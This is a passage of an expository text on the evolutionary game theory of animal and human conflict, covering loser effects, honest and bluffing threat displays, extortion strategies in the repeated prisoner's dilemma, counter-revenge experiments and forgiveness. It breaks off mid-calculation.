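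Massote and colleagues suggest that weapons evolve where losers have little chance of breeding. Males of some non-pollinating fig wasps fight inside the fig for females, sometimes to the death, and the losers rarely reproduce. Such a male should keep fighting even against a stronger opponent, like the desperate latecomers in Grafen's argument about territories. Animals may also be unable to gather information about an opponent while it is hitting them. In some species, rivals seem to compare strength while they display, but decide when to quit by their own limits once they use their weapons. The results varied widely within each group, so the pattern is a poor guide to any one species. But where it holds, a strong defender can't count on its strength to end a fight early.

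### Why beaten animals yield sooner

An animal can also learn about its strength from earlier fights. A loser effect makes an animal more likely to lose after a defeat, and a winner effect makes it more likely to win after a victory, even against new opponents. A second defeat isn't necessarily due to a loser effect, because the animal may simply be weak. In *Rats Benefit from Winner and Loser Effects*, Lehner, Rutte and Taborsky (2011) therefore chose at random which male rats would win and which would lose.

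Researchers put two unfamiliar rats in a cage connected by a tube to a second cage containing a food pellet. To produce losers, they matched ten rats with previous winners that were 5 to 10 percent heavier, and all ten lost. Twenty minutes later, each loser met a rat of its own weight that had not fought before, and all ten lost again. To produce winners, they matched twelve rats with opponents from a weaker laboratory strain, and all twelve won. Against inexperienced rats of their own weight, eight of the twelve then won, one lost, and three had encounters with no clear winner. In a third encounter, again with the weaker strain, experienced winners attacked sooner than they had the first time but were less aggressive overall.

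The loser effect was therefore stronger than the winner effect, as it usually is. In 2006, Rutte, Taborsky and Brinkhof pooled similar experiments on many species and found that losing a contest made animals less than a fifth as likely to win their next one, while winning nearly doubled their chances.

Lehner and colleagues argue that the losers benefited from yielding, because they received far fewer attacks in the second encounter (a median of 0.5, down from 9). This comparison is weak, since the losers' first opponents were heavier and had just won a fight, while their second opponents were neither heavier nor experienced. The losers may also still have been tired after twenty minutes. Tiredness can't explain why the winners kept winning, though, and the comparison between the winners' two encounters is more convincing because both were with the same strain.

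Selection may favour the loser effect because a defeat is evidence of weakness. Suppose half the animals are strong and half weak, the strong always beat the weak, and opponents of the same kind are evenly matched. An untried animal has a 50 percent chance of beating a random opponent. Only one in four of the animals that lose their first fight are strong, so a loser's chance of winning the next is 37.5 percent. If the winner gains a prize worth 5 and the loser suffers an injury that takes away 4, an animal should leave when its chance of winning is below about 44 percent. An untried animal therefore gains 0.5 on average by fighting, but one that has just lost its first fight would lose about 0.6 by fighting again. Leaving after a defeat does make the strong quarter of the losers give up prizes they would probably have won, and they will not discover the mistake unless they fight again.

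In other models, such as those that van Doorn and colleagues published in 2003, the last result is a convention. If the previous loser always gives way, two animals avoid further fights even if they are equally strong, as they do when latecomers yield to owners. This convention is simplest between animals that recognise each other. Lehner's rats met strangers, so their behaviour fits the information account more easily. On either account, one beating can protect the winner from later challenges, and in a species with loser effects it may protect other animals too.

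### Strength and anger in people

People can judge strength by sight. Sell, Cosmides and colleagues (2009) found in *Human Adaptations for the Visual Assessment of Strength and Fighting Ability* that people's estimates of men's fighting ability tracked the men's upper-body strength. Their estimates for women were less accurate but still better than chance.

In another paper from 2009, Aaron Sell, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides proposed that strong people should also get angry more easily. They reasoned that a strong man can do others more harm, so he expects them to have a higher welfare tradeoff ratio, the weight that one person gives another's welfare. When the hungry traveller killed a milk goat, its owner learned that the traveller's ratio was below a third. An owner who expected a ratio of a half would have reason to feel insulted, but one who expected a quarter would not. A strong man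 is also more likely to win if his anger leads to a fight.

Sell and his co-authors measured American students' upper-body strength on weight-lifting machines, as Pacific Standard's *Putin’s Pecs* describes, and compared it with their answers to questions about anger, fighting and the use of force. *Explaining the sex difference in depression with a unified bargaining model* summarises the findings. Stronger men were more prone to anger, had fought more, felt more entitled, reported more success in conflicts and viewed both personal and political aggression more favourably. Among women, attractiveness, not strength, predicted all of these except a history of fighting. Sell and his co-authors take attractiveness to be another source of bargaining power, since an attractive person has more benefits to withhold, which would mean that anger depends on more than fighting ability.

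The students described their own tempers, and strong men may like to think of themselves as dangerous. A study of the Aka, hunter-gatherers in central Africa, avoided this problem by asking people about one another. Stronger people had a reputation for getting angry, and people known for anger were also known for violence. Neither study establishes whether strength leads to anger or anger to strength. Strong men may have learned that anger works for them, much as the winning rats learned to attack sooner, and men who get angry easily may build up their strength.

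### When the weak hit back

If people generally yield to the strong, those with little power should rarely retaliate against those with more. Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2015), in *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment*, tested this with 120 people playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma. After each round, players could give up 1 unit to punish their partner. A weak player's punishment took 1 unit from the partner, and a strong player's took 4. Everyone played about 50 rounds each with a partner of the same type and a partner of the other type, and could sit out any round.

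Retaliation here meant punishing a partner who had just cooperated, one round after that partner had punished the player for defecting. Weak players retaliated against strong punishers in 21 percent of cases and strong players in 24 percent, a negligible difference. No player retaliated against a weak punisher. The percentages are rough because there were only 107 opportunities to retaliate, but they suggest that players responded to how much the punishment had hurt them, not to how dangerous the punisher was.

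In *Power Asymmetries and Punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma with Variable Cooperative Investment* (2016), Bone and colleagues ran a similar experiment with another 120 players, who now chose how long to cooperate in each round, from 0 to 5 seconds. A strong player's punishment took 6 units from the partner. Punishment again provoked retaliation, and neither the player's own power nor the partner's reliably changed how much players retaliated. Weak players did treat strong partners differently in other respects.

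| Weak players' behaviour | With a weak partner | With a strong partner |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated (2015) | 70 percent of rounds | 77 percent |
| Sat out (2015) | 12 percent of rounds | 19 percent |
| Median time cooperating (2016) | 2.5 seconds | 3.3 seconds |
| Punished a less cooperative partner (2016) | 19 percent of cases | 14 percent |
| Sat out (2016) | 1 percent of rounds | 7 percent |

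Weak players were thus somewhat more careful with strong partners, and sitting out is the closest thing in these games to leaving a fight. But once a strong partner had punished them, they were as ready as anyone to hit back. Being punished didn't make players more cooperative in either experiment.

These results count against the idea that people automatically defer to the powerful, but the games are a poor test of the rule for giving way. In a real fight, a weak man may be injured without landing a blow, whereas a weak player's punishment in the games always worked. A strong partner could take at most 4 units (24 pence) in reply in the first experiment and 12 pence in the second. The instructions also called the players "type 1" and "type 2", so the players may not have thought of themselves as weak or strong.

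Bone and colleagues contrast their players with cleaner fish, which eat parasites off the skin of larger fish and often work in pairs. If the female cheats by biting the fish being cleaned, her larger male partner chases her, and she behaves better at the next inspection. Females never retaliate, and Bone and colleagues point out that a female who did might start a fight that killed her. They suggest letting players in future experiments escalate their punishments.

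Some evidence suggests that people take strength into account when nothing limits the harm. In a 2014 field study by Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and Rockenbach, both men and women were more likely to confront female litterers than male ones. When asked why they might not confront a litterer, people most often said they feared retaliation.

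## Bluff and intimidation

People who leave a litterer alone are judging him by how dangerous he looks, and a weak man can look dangerous too. Some signs of strength are hard to fake. According to *Game theory in biology*, biologists broadly agree that rivals can judge a red deer's size or strength from his roar. But even a weak crab can hold out its claws as a threat. The early game theorists reasoned that if such a threat worked, every weak animal would make it, and opponents would learn to ignore it.

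### Why a cheap threat can be honest

In 1985 Magnus Enquist showed that a threat can stay honest even if making it takes no effort. In his game, two animals compete for a prize. Half of animals are strong and half are weak, and the strong always beat the weak. Each animal knows its own strength but can't see its opponent's. Each makes one of two displays, A or B, at the same moment as the other, and then decides what to do.

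In the honest strategy described in Számadó's *When honesty and cheating pay off* (2017), strong animals show signal A and weak ones show signal B. A strong animal attacks at once if it sees A, but gives its opponent a chance to leave if it sees B. A weak animal leaves if it sees A and attacks if it sees B.

Suppose the prize is worth 2 and a fight between equals takes 0.5 from each, so each gains 0.5 on average. A weak animal loses 4 when a strong one attacks it, even if it tries to run.

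| Weak animal's display | Against a strong animal | Against a weak animal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| B (honest) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| A (bluff) | −4 | 2 | −1 |

The bluffer takes the prize from other weak animals without a fight, but strong animals mistake it for an equal and attack. With these payoffs, bluffing is a mistake as long as the attack takes more than 1.5 from it. More generally, Hurd shows in *Is Signalling of Fighting Ability Costlier for Weaker Individuals?* (1997) that bluffing is a mistake only if the extra harm a weak animal suffers by fighting a strong one instead of an equal exceeds half the value of the prize. If the prize were worth 8, a bluffer would average 2 and an honest weak animal 1.75, so threats over very valuable prizes deserve less trust.

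Honesty also depends on strong animals attacking immediately. If they waited, a bluffer could escape unhurt, and its payoff would average 1. Strong animals have a reason not to wait, because hesitating puts them at a disadvantage against an opponent that really is as strong.

Hurd then attached a penalty to one display and found, surprisingly, that weak animals could be the ones to use it. Strong animals can win by fighting, so they gain less from a display that prevents fights and are quicker to give it up when it carries a penalty. Suppose a strong animal loses 0.2 in beating a weak one. If display A took 0.2 from any animal that used it, strong animals would do better with the display that had no penalty, and weak animals would use A to signal that they are weak.

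Enquist's mechanism doesn't fully solve the problem of the herder who rages convincingly but never chases anyone. Bluffers in the game get caught because strong animals that want the same prize attack them. But a thief who believes the herder's rage goes elsewhere, so the herder is found out only if somebody tests him.

### When some of the weak bluff

Threats can also be honest only some of the time. Suppose only a quarter of the animals are strong. A lone bluffer now averages 0.5 and an honest weak animal 0.375, so bluffing spreads. But as bluffers become more common, they meet each other more often, and when they do, both run away and each has an even chance of the prize. Once a third of the weak animals bluff, bluffers and honest weak animals both average 0.25. Half of all threats are then false, but a weak animal that sees a threat should still leave, because it would lose 4 if the threat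 were real. The balance lasts only if hesitating is still riskier for strong animals than charging at an opponent that may run.

Számadó proposed this kind of mixture, and other researchers doubted that it would evolve. Hamblin and Hurd, and later Helgesen and colleagues, started simulations with random or nearly random strategies and found that no signalling developed. Számadó reran the game with the full set of strategies and found that both honest and partly dishonest signalling evolved readily, especially when the population began with only a few strategies. In theory, then, honest threats can last, but it is less clear how they get started. Noble, in *Tough guys don't dance*, let simulated animals watch each other advance and retreat in something closer to real time. About a quarter of their contests ended in all-out fights, much as when they couldn't see each other, so they apparently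 learned nothing useful from each other's movements.

*The Cost of Threat Displays and the Stability of Deceptive Communication* (1995), by Eldridge Adams and Michael Mesterton-Gibbons, models bluffing when an animal that threatens risks extra harm if its opponent attacks anyway. The weak face the greatest risk, but they also gain the most from a successful threat, because they have little chance of winning by force. At the ESS, the strongest and the weakest animals threaten, and those in between do not.

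An illustration shows how this can happen. Suppose a shelter is worth 10 and a threat drives off half of all intruders.

| Resident | Average without a threat | If the threat works | If the threat fails | Average with a threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0 | 10 | −8 | 1 |
| Middling | 5 | 10 | −1 | 4.5 |
| Strong | 9 | 10 | 8.6 | 9.3 |

A weak resident would lose the shelter anyway, so it gains a lot if its threat works. A middling resident keeps the shelter half the time without threatening, so a threat risks too much. A strong resident risks almost nothing. Intruders still have reason to take threats seriously because some come from strong residents, which they should most avoid. Bluffing is always part of the stable outcome in this model, but only under some conditions in Enquist's. The extra harm must fall on animals whose threats fail. If every animal that threatened suffered it,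 there would be no ESS.

### Mantis shrimps that cannot fight

Adams was thinking of mantis shrimps, crustaceans that live in cavities in tropical shallows and defend them with clubbed limbs that can smash a crab's shell. For four to ten days after they moult, they are too soft to hurt a rival.

In 1983, Rick Steger and Roy Caldwell tested how newly moulted, soft-shelled mantis shrimp respond to intruders. They gave each resident a cavity and then introduced a hard-shelled intruder, according to Mykietiak's (2010) summary in *Best Annotated Bibliography 2009*. Newly moulted residents spread their clubs in threat in 15 of 17 trials. Hard-shelled residents did so in only 4 of 19 and usually attacked instead. When the threat failed to deter an intruder, the soft-shelled resident always fled.

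An intruder that meets a threat instead of a blow therefore has reason to suspect a bluff. If one resident in ten were newly moulted, about a third of threats would be bluffs by newly moulted shrimps, which would make up only 2 percent of the residents that did not threaten. But the other two-thirds of threats would come from shrimps that could do real damage. If hard-shelled residents always won, challenging a threat would be worthwhile only when the cavity was worth more than twice what the intruder would lose by fighting one.

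Adams, who watched hundreds of confrontations in Panama, told the University of Rochester (1995) that these threats often drive opponents off. *Deception in Stomatopods* adds that newly moulted residents that did not threaten were much more likely to be injured and evicted. Part of that difference may come from the choice of opponent, since soft residents bluffed more against intruders of their own size or smaller and commonly abandoned the cavity to much larger ones.

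### Fiddler crabs with weak claws

A male fiddler crab has one enormous claw, which he uses to fight for burrows and attract females. If he loses it, he grows another of about the same size, but it is lighter and weaker and never regains the original form. Crabs cannot tell the two kinds of claw apart, and Patricia Backwell and colleagues found in 2000 that males with regrown claws still deterred rivals from starting fights.

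The share of males with regrown claws varies between populations. *Fiddler Crabs Use Dishonesty to Deter Rivals* (2008) puts it at about 7 percent in an Australian population, while Muramatsu and Koga, in *Fighting with an unreliable weapon*, counted 29 among 139 fighting males on a Japanese mudflat, or 21 percent. Rivals there did not single them out. Muramatsu and Koga saw 42 fights between a male with an original claw and one with a regrown claw, close to the 40.3 expected by chance.

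A regrown claw is a handicap once a fight begins. Males with regrown claws won 15 of the 36 fights against males with original claws that had a clear outcome, but they were usually the larger crab. Muramatsu and Koga estimated that they had a 29 percent chance of beating an opponent with a claw of equal length, and needed a claw about 2 millimetres longer for an even chance. Males with regrown claws mostly gave up when the claws locked together. Only 2 of the 36 fights reached the stage where one crab tries to fling the other, compared with 17 of 73 between males with original claws. Males with regrown claws behaved much like the strategy Bully, which backs down when its opponent hits back.

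Other males seem to allow for the possibility of a bluff. Claws lock more tightly when both crabs have their large claw on the same side. When both males had original claws, 63 percent of fights were between same-sided opponents, compared with 40 percent when at least one claw was regrown. Males with original claws also often persisted against a rival with a bigger claw. One evicted a rival whose regrown claw was 43 percent longer than his own.

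A crab that can choose its opponents is better placed to bluff. An intruder can look for an owner that is likely to back down, while an owner has to face any intruder that turns up. In *Dishonest signalling of fighting ability and multiple performance traits*, Lailvaux, Reaney and Backwell (2008) found that in the Australian species, owners with original claws kept their burrows in 92 of 98 fights against intruders that also had original claws. Owners with regrown claws kept theirs in only 24 of 34. Intruders with regrown claws did no worse than other intruders.

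The crabs fit Enquist's model only partly. A bluffer that can let go before a fight becomes dangerous risks less than one that cannot escape, so the risk of attack should deter bluffing less. But a crab gets a weak claw only by losing a strong one, so the number of bluffers may depend more on how often males lose claws than on how well bluffing works.

### Fighting in front of an audience

A bluff or a fight can also influence animals that are only watching. Scientific American's *Eavesdropping Increases Violence Among Animals* reports that researchers have seen Siamese fighting fish and nightingales follow contests between others. Rufus Johnstone added these eavesdroppers to the Hawk-Dove game in 2001. In his model, an eavesdropper attacks an opponent that lost its last contest and only displays to one that won.

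With a prize of 2 and an injury that takes away 4, the stable population without eavesdroppers is half Hawks and half Doves. When eavesdropping is possible, it is 50 percent Hawks, 40 percent eavesdroppers and 10 percent Doves. At any moment 69 percent of Hawks won their last contest, compared with 6 percent of Doves, so eavesdroppers usually give way to Hawks and attack Doves. A winner therefore gets both the prize and an easier next contest.

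Eavesdropping raises the share of contests that are fights from 25 to 44 percent and lowers the average payoff from 0.5 to 0.125. Eavesdroppers avoid some fights by yielding to proven winners. If the animals attacked just as often but at random, 49 percent of contests would be fights. But having an audience makes the animals more aggressive, and this adds more fights than yielding prevents.

### How extortion works

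A player can also use a partner's self-interest against him without any threat display. In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that let one player fix the relationship between the two players' payoffs, whatever the other does. The two herders who guard or sleep each night get 3 each if both guard and 1 each if both sleep, while a lone sleeper gets 5 and his partner gets 0. An extortioner can ensure that his surplus, the amount he gets above 1, is, say, three times his partner's.

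He does this by following a rule that depends only on what happened the night before.

| Last night | Extortioner's surplus | Partner's surplus | Chance that the extortioner guards tonight | Change from last night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both guarded | 2 | 2 | 9/13 | −4/13 |
| Only the extortioner guarded | −1 | 4 | 0 | −1 |
| Only the partner guarded | 4 | −1 | 7/13 | +7/13 |
| Both slept | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

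The last column is his chance of guarding tonight minus what he did last night, counting guarding as 1 and sleeping as 0. Each figure is his own surplus minus three times his partner's, all divided by 13. After both guard, for example, it is (2 − 6)/13, or −4/13. The chance that he guards stays between 0 and 1, so over many nights these changes must average out to zero. His average surplus must therefore be three times his partner's. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2012) gives this proof in general form.

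| How often the partner guards | Partner averages | Extortioner averages |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Half the nights, at random | 1.52 | 2.56 |
| Two nights in three, at random | 1.67 | 3.00 |
| Every night | 1.91 | 3.73 |

A partner who learns what works best for him will end up guarding every night, because the more he guards, the more he gets. The extortioner then gets more than the 3 he would get if both always guarded, as *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012) notes.

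Two extortioners who meet get only 1 each, because each insists on three times the other's surplus, which is possible only if both have none. Extortion therefore limits its own spread within a single population, since extortioners meet more often as they become more common. Hilbe and colleagues found that it persists only in very small populations, where beating your partner matters more than getting a high payoff. In larger populations it can help to displace constant defectors, but win-stay, lose-shift then replaces it.

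Extortioners do much better when they come from one population and their victims from another, as with rulers and subjects, or animals and the microbes that live inside them, because they then never meet other extortioners. They still have to resist the temptation to sleep every night and take 5 when their partner guards every night. In simulations by Hilbe and colleagues, neither hosts nor microbes could extort the other when both adapted equally fast. When the microbes adapted faster, the hosts became extortioners and took more than 90 percent of the surplus. The side that adapted more slowly prevailed, as the stubborn victim did against the learning thief.

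### Refusing an extortioner

A partner who understands what the extortioner is doing can also refuse to cooperate until the terms improve. *Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2021) explains that this turns the game into an ultimatum game. Refusal hurts the extortioner more than the partner. A partner who sleeps one night in three loses 0.24 points a night compared with guarding every night, but the extortioner loses 0.73 and is left with 3, the same as if both men had always guarded. If the partner refuses more often than that, the extortioner does worse than he would under fair cooperation. Sleeping one night in three for a hundred nights would lose the partner 24 points, which he would recover in about 22 nights if the extortioner then began to cooperate fully.

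People do refuse to give in to extortion. In a 2014 experiment, Hilbe and colleagues had volunteers play against computers programmed to be either extortionate or generous. The volunteers cooperated only half as often with the extortionate computers as with the generous ones, and the generous computers earned more. *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2015) suggests that the volunteers may have had too few rounds to learn that cooperating was in their interest. Because the computers' strategies were fixed, these games couldn't show whether refusal changes an extortioner's behaviour.

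Becks and Milinski (2019), in *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, tested this with people on both sides. They put 102 students in pairs for 49 rounds. Each round paid both players 30 cents if they cooperated and 10 cents if they defected. If only one defected, that player got 50 cents and the other got nothing. In some pairs, one randomly chosen player could win an extra 10 euros by earning at least 10 percent more than his partner. In others, either player could win this bonus. The rest played without it.

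| | No bonus | Bonus for one chosen player | Bonus open to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative choices | 55 percent | 35 percent | 35 percent |
| Rounds in which both defected | 24 percent | 46 percent | 45 percent |
| Average earnings per round | 23 cents | 19 cents | 19 cents |

Without the bonus, Becks and Milinski found generous players but no extortioners. With it, many players behaved like extortioners, and their partners often defected even though they would have earned more by cooperating throughout. The extortioners did not give in, and when only one player could win the bonus, they became less likely to return cooperation in the last 19 rounds than in the first 30. Their partners' defections left the extortioners with less from the game itself than the partners of generous players earned, and only the bonus made extortion worthwhile. The bonus was worth more than an average player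 earned over all 49 rounds.

The players only roughly fit Press and Dyson's definition of extortioners, and Becks and Milinski picked them out partly because they had earned more than their partners. The experiment also does not show that fear of refusal kept players in the other pairs from extorting, because they may never have wanted to.

Still, it shows clearly what a stubborn drive can and can't do. A partner who only learned from his payoffs would settle for the smaller share. A partner who resents being exploited refuses even at a loss, without working out whether the extortioner will relent, so he is committed in much the same way as the furious herder. If most people are like this, extortion stops being worthwhile for anyone without an outside reward. But the students who refused did not get better terms by refusing alone, since their opponents had a reason to be just as stubborn.

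Leaving would have been the simplest answer to extortion, but the students could not leave their partners. Afterwards Becks and Milinski asked them how much they would like to play with the same partner again, on a scale from 1 (very much) to 7 (not at all). Partners gave generous players an average of 2.0, and gave extortioners 5.1 in the pairs where only one player could win the bonus.

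## Counter-revenge and forgiveness

An avenger often meets an opponent as stubborn as he is, as did the students who refused an extortioner's terms. The thief whom a herder beats has a revenge drive too. McCullough and colleagues think the risk of retaliation by the target or his relatives, friends and allies is usually a bigger drawback of revenge than the trouble of taking it.

Such counter-revenge can cancel the benefit of deterrence. Suppose each fight takes 3 from the herder, and after each one the thief comes back for another with the same probability. If he comes back half the time, there are two fights on average, and if he comes back four times in five, there are five. The herder who beat his neighbour to stop a theft every season saved goats worth 18, so it would take six fights to cancel his gain. The herder who beat a passing thief, and so put off two neighbours who heard about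 it, saved only 4. He loses on average if thieves come back more than one time in four.

### Models in which offenders hit back

Most models of how punishment evolved in groups left out counter-revenge, so members could fine a freeloader but he could not retaliate. Janssen and Bushman (2008), in *Evolution of cooperation and altruistic punishment when retaliation is possible*, allowed retaliation and found that cooperation and punishment then failed to evolve in larger populations.

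Wolff (2012), in *Retaliation and the role for punishment in the evolution of cooperation*, objected that Janssen and Bushman had simply assumed that people retaliate, although retaliation could not have evolved in the situations they studied. Wolff's own model looks for conditions in which hitting back is an advantage. Three people meet repeatedly, and in each round everyone decides whether to contribute. In one version, contributing takes 1 from a member and gives 2 to each of the others. Members can then give up 0.5 to fine someone 1.5, and the target can do the same in return. There are four strategies:

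- Punishers contribute and fine anyone who doesn't. If the target hits back, they stop fining people and become conditional cooperators.
- Conditional cooperators never fine anyone, and keep contributing as long as at least one other member contributed in the last round.
- Reluctant cooperators freeload until someone fines them, and then become conditional cooperators.
- Retaliators never contribute and always hit back.

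A retaliator who joins two punishers loses 3 in fines and another 1 by hitting back at both. The punishers then leave him alone, but each keeps contributing because the other does. The retaliator benefits from their contributions without giving up the 1 per round himself, so he gains overall if groups last more than four rounds on average. Longer relationships therefore favour retaliation here, although they usually favour cooperation.

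When groups last five rounds on average, the population can settle into a state where half the members are conditional cooperators and the rest are freeloaders. Enough of the freeloaders are retaliators to keep punishers out. Half the members contribute in the first round. After that, a conditional cooperator continues only if at least one of the other two group members contributed, which happens three times in four, so contributions fall to 37.5 percent. But if mutation keeps reintroducing every strategy at a rate of 1 percent, there are always a few punishers to push reluctant cooperators into contributing. Contributions then rise to 60.4 percent in the first round and 52.9 percent later.

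In groups that last two and a half rounds on average, a retaliator can't invade a population of punishers, because the group breaks up before he has recovered the 4 he lost. Cooperation still doesn't last if there are mutations. Conditional cooperators replace the punishers because they don't fine anyone, and freeloaders then take over. Punishers return once retaliators have become rare, but the periods of cooperation tend to be shorter than the periods without it.

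Retaliators succeed in this model only because punishers give up the first time someone hits back. A person with a strong revenge drive might keep punishing. Wolff left out punishers who never give up because they do no better than those who do. That is true against retaliators who never change their behaviour, the only kind in the model. Persistence might succeed against retaliators who could learn that hitting back doesn't work.

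### Why the best earners did not punish

Dreber, Rand and colleagues (2008), in *Winners don't punish*, studied counter-revenge between two players. They had 104 people in Boston play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in pairs, with a 75 percent chance of another round after each one, so games lasted four rounds on average. A player who cooperated gave up 1 unit so that the partner gained 2 or, in other sessions, 3. A player who defected took 1 from the partner. In half of the sessions players could also punish, giving up 1 to take 4 from the partner. The partner could then punish in the next round.

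| Share of all choices | Cooperation, no punishment allowed | Cooperation, punishment allowed | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperating gives the partner 2 | 21.2 percent | 52.4 percent | 7.6 percent |
| Cooperating gives the partner 3 | 43.0 percent | 59.7 percent | 5.8 percent |

Players cooperated more when they could punish, but they didn't earn significantly more on average, because the punishments cancelled out the gains. Players who punished more earned less. In the sessions where cooperating gave the partner 2, the five highest earners never punished anyone.

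A player whose partner defects gets 0 by defecting too and −2 by punishing, so punishing is worthwhile only if it restores cooperation. When cooperating gives the partner 2, mutual cooperation earns each player 1 per round. With an average of three rounds left, punishment would have to restore cooperation in at least two more cases out of three than defecting would. Typically, it didn't restore cooperation. In one game, a player cooperated, suffered a defection and then punished three times in a row. The partner defected once more and then punished four times, continuing even after the first player had stopped. After six rounds, the first player had −20 and the partner −14, when they could have earned 6 each.

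The low earners might just have met more defectors by chance. Dreber and colleagues therefore looked only at how players responded when a partner defected, and found the same pattern. The best earners usually defected in return, as a tit-for-tat player would, and the worst earners punished.

The main objection to taking this as evidence against revenge is that punishers could not build a lasting reputation. After each game, players got a new random partner who knew nothing of their past behavior. The average player had 24 partners, so a punisher who impressed one had to start again with the next. Dreber and colleagues defend the repeated game as realistic because our ancestors lived in small groups where people knew each other and would find out what others had done. But in such a group, a punisher's later partners would also have heard about him. When Dos Santos and colleagues let players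 in a helping game learn who had punished, the punishers recovered their losses.

The experiment is therefore good evidence that punishment is a poor way of dealing with a single partner who can hit back, but it provides little evidence about onlookers. Dreber and colleagues suggest that punishment may have evolved for other purposes, such as forcing weaker individuals to submit.

### Vendettas between students

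Most group experiments allow only one round of fines, so the fines can't grow into feuds. In *I Dare You to Punish Me* (2012), Fehl, Sommerfeld and colleagues allowed five. They put 96 biology students into groups of four to play the shared-pot game, in which each could pay in 1 euro, before the rounds of punishment began. For every 10 cents a student gave up, the target lost 30, and everyone could see who had punished whom. The students did this three times, with new groups each time. Another 42 students played a similar game in pairs, five times each.

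Fehl and colleagues counted a vendetta whenever one student punished another, the target retaliated, and the first student punished again. They found 71 in the groups and 12 in the pairs. The vendettas in groups lasted 3.9 rounds on average, and almost half ended only because there were no rounds left. Students who took part in them earned an average of 10.44 euros, compared with 17.05 for those who never did.

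A vendetta followed in only 23 percent of cases when someone who had paid into the pot punished a freeloader, but in about half when the first punishment was unfair or its reason was unclear, as when one contributor punished another. Many freeloaders seem to have accepted punishment they deserved, as a contrite tit-for-tat player does. Because the first punishments fell mostly on freeloaders, this may explain why contributions rose from 48 percent in the first game to 72 percent in the third despite the fighting.

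Fehl and colleagues conclude that people are more prone to vendettas in groups than in pairs. The difference is smaller than it looks, because a group of four contains six pairs of people. The groups had about 0.16 vendettas per pair in each game, compared with 0.11 among the students who played in pairs. The students in pairs also had less to quarrel about, since they cooperated about 80 percent of the time, and their smallest punishment cost five times as much as the groups' did.

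In the second and third games, when the students could guess how many rounds there would be, about ten of the 96 spent heavily on punishment in the last round, when nobody could hit back. In more than 40 percent of cases they were avenging a punishment from one of the first three rounds. They could not have been trying to protect themselves, because they knew that they would never meet the same people again and that their next group would not know what they had done. A drive to get even explains this better than deterrence does, though they could evidently hold it back until it was safe.

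### How fear of revenge can restrain both sides

Feuds are much less common when people can expect them. Nikos Nikiforakis and Dirk Engelmann ran a similar game in 2011 in which punishment rounds continued only as long as somebody was still punishing. Fehl and colleagues counted only 0.03 vendettas per group per game, compared with 0.99 in their own. *Counter-Punishment, Communication, and Cooperation among Partners* explains that Nikiforakis and Engelmann's players adopted strategies that prevented feuds. When players kept the same identification numbers throughout, so that a quarrel could carry over from one round of the game to the next, they became far less willing to punish freeloaders, and cooperation declined.

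The prospect of counter-revenge protects freeloaders as well as honest people. Raihani and Bshary point out that in most experiments where people cooperate more when they can punish, the targets of punishment can't retaliate.

The same fear can restrain two sides that both want revenge. *The Paradoxes of Revenge in Conflicts* (Amegashie and Runkel, 2008) models two factions that repeatedly fight over a resource, such as land. Fighting harder improves a faction's chance of winning but also destroys more of the other side's lives and property. Each faction's record of what it has suffered grows with every attack and shrinks as people rebuild and forget. The larger the record, the more the faction wants to win, because victory brings revenge as well as land.

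Each attack in such a conflict gives the other side more to avenge, so the conflict might be expected to escalate. But a faction that foresees this has a reason to attack less, which Amegashie and Runkel (2012) call self-deterrence. Their paper, *The Paradox of Revenge in Conflicts*, compares these two opposing effects in a simpler game with only two periods.

A small example shows how they can balance. Two equal factions fight over a prize worth 20 in each of two rounds, and a faction's chance of winning is its share of the total effort. Each unit of effort lowers the payoff of the faction that makes it by 1 and does one unit of harm to the other. Harm in the first round can make the victim value the second prize more.

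| How harm adds to the second prize | Effort per faction, round one | Effort per faction, round two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| It adds nothing | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Every unit adds 1 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Every unit beyond the first 4 adds 2 | 4 | 5 | 9 |

In the second row, both factions fight less at first to avoid provoking each other, but they still end up with something to avenge, and their extra effort in the second round uses up what they saved in the first. In the third row, people overlook minor harm but react strongly to anything worse. Each faction does exactly as much harm as the other will overlook, so neither has anything to avenge, and they fight less than factions with no desire for revenge would.

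Amegashie and Runkel found that in the longer conflict, too, self-deterrence can be strong enough that the factions put in less effort than they would without a desire for revenge. If the factions instead commit to a plan in advance and don't respond to events, there is no self-deterrence. The conflict then settles down only if people forget quickly enough, the factions are similar enough or they don't value revenge too highly. In that case a weaker faction can also fight harder when the stronger one's military power increases, which would not happen without a desire for revenge.

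They suggest that self-deterrence may have helped end the conflict between Protestants and Catholics in Ireland, though they acknowledge other possible reasons, such as outside mediation. The example illustrates the idea but doesn't test it. The factions in the model want revenge, but they still work out how much each attack will provoke the other side and limit their effort accordingly. The students in Fehl and colleagues' groups were often less careful. Self-deterrence requires people to predict the other side's anger before they act, even if they can't control their own anger afterwards.

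### Forgiveness as a second system

McCullough and colleagues use "forgiveness" to mean a change in what the victim wants. The victim becomes less eager to retaliate against the offender or avoid him, and wishes him well again. A herder who leaves a thief alone because he is afraid of him hasn't forgiven him. The researchers think selection favoured the ability to forgive because revenge can turn a friend into an enemy, and finding and learning to trust a new friend takes time and effort.

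In their view, revenge and forgiveness are two ways of getting better treatment. A beating raises only the offender's monitored regard, whereas forgiveness is meant to raise his intrinsic regard, so that he treats the victim well even when nobody would find out. The forgiver makes clear that the harm mattered and offers to resume good relations if it doesn't happen again. Generous tit-for-tat, by contrast, overlooks some defections at random, whoever the partner is.

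McCullough and colleagues propose that two estimates decide between forgiveness and revenge. One is the future value of the relationship, and the other is the risk that the offender will do further harm. Suppose a neighbour who has stolen a goat also helps the herder with his harvest, which is worth 1 a season, and they have nine seasons left together. A beating would lose the herder 3 and end both the thefts and the help. If the neighbour would steal a goat worth 2 with probability q each season, forgiving him brings

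9 × (1 − 2q),

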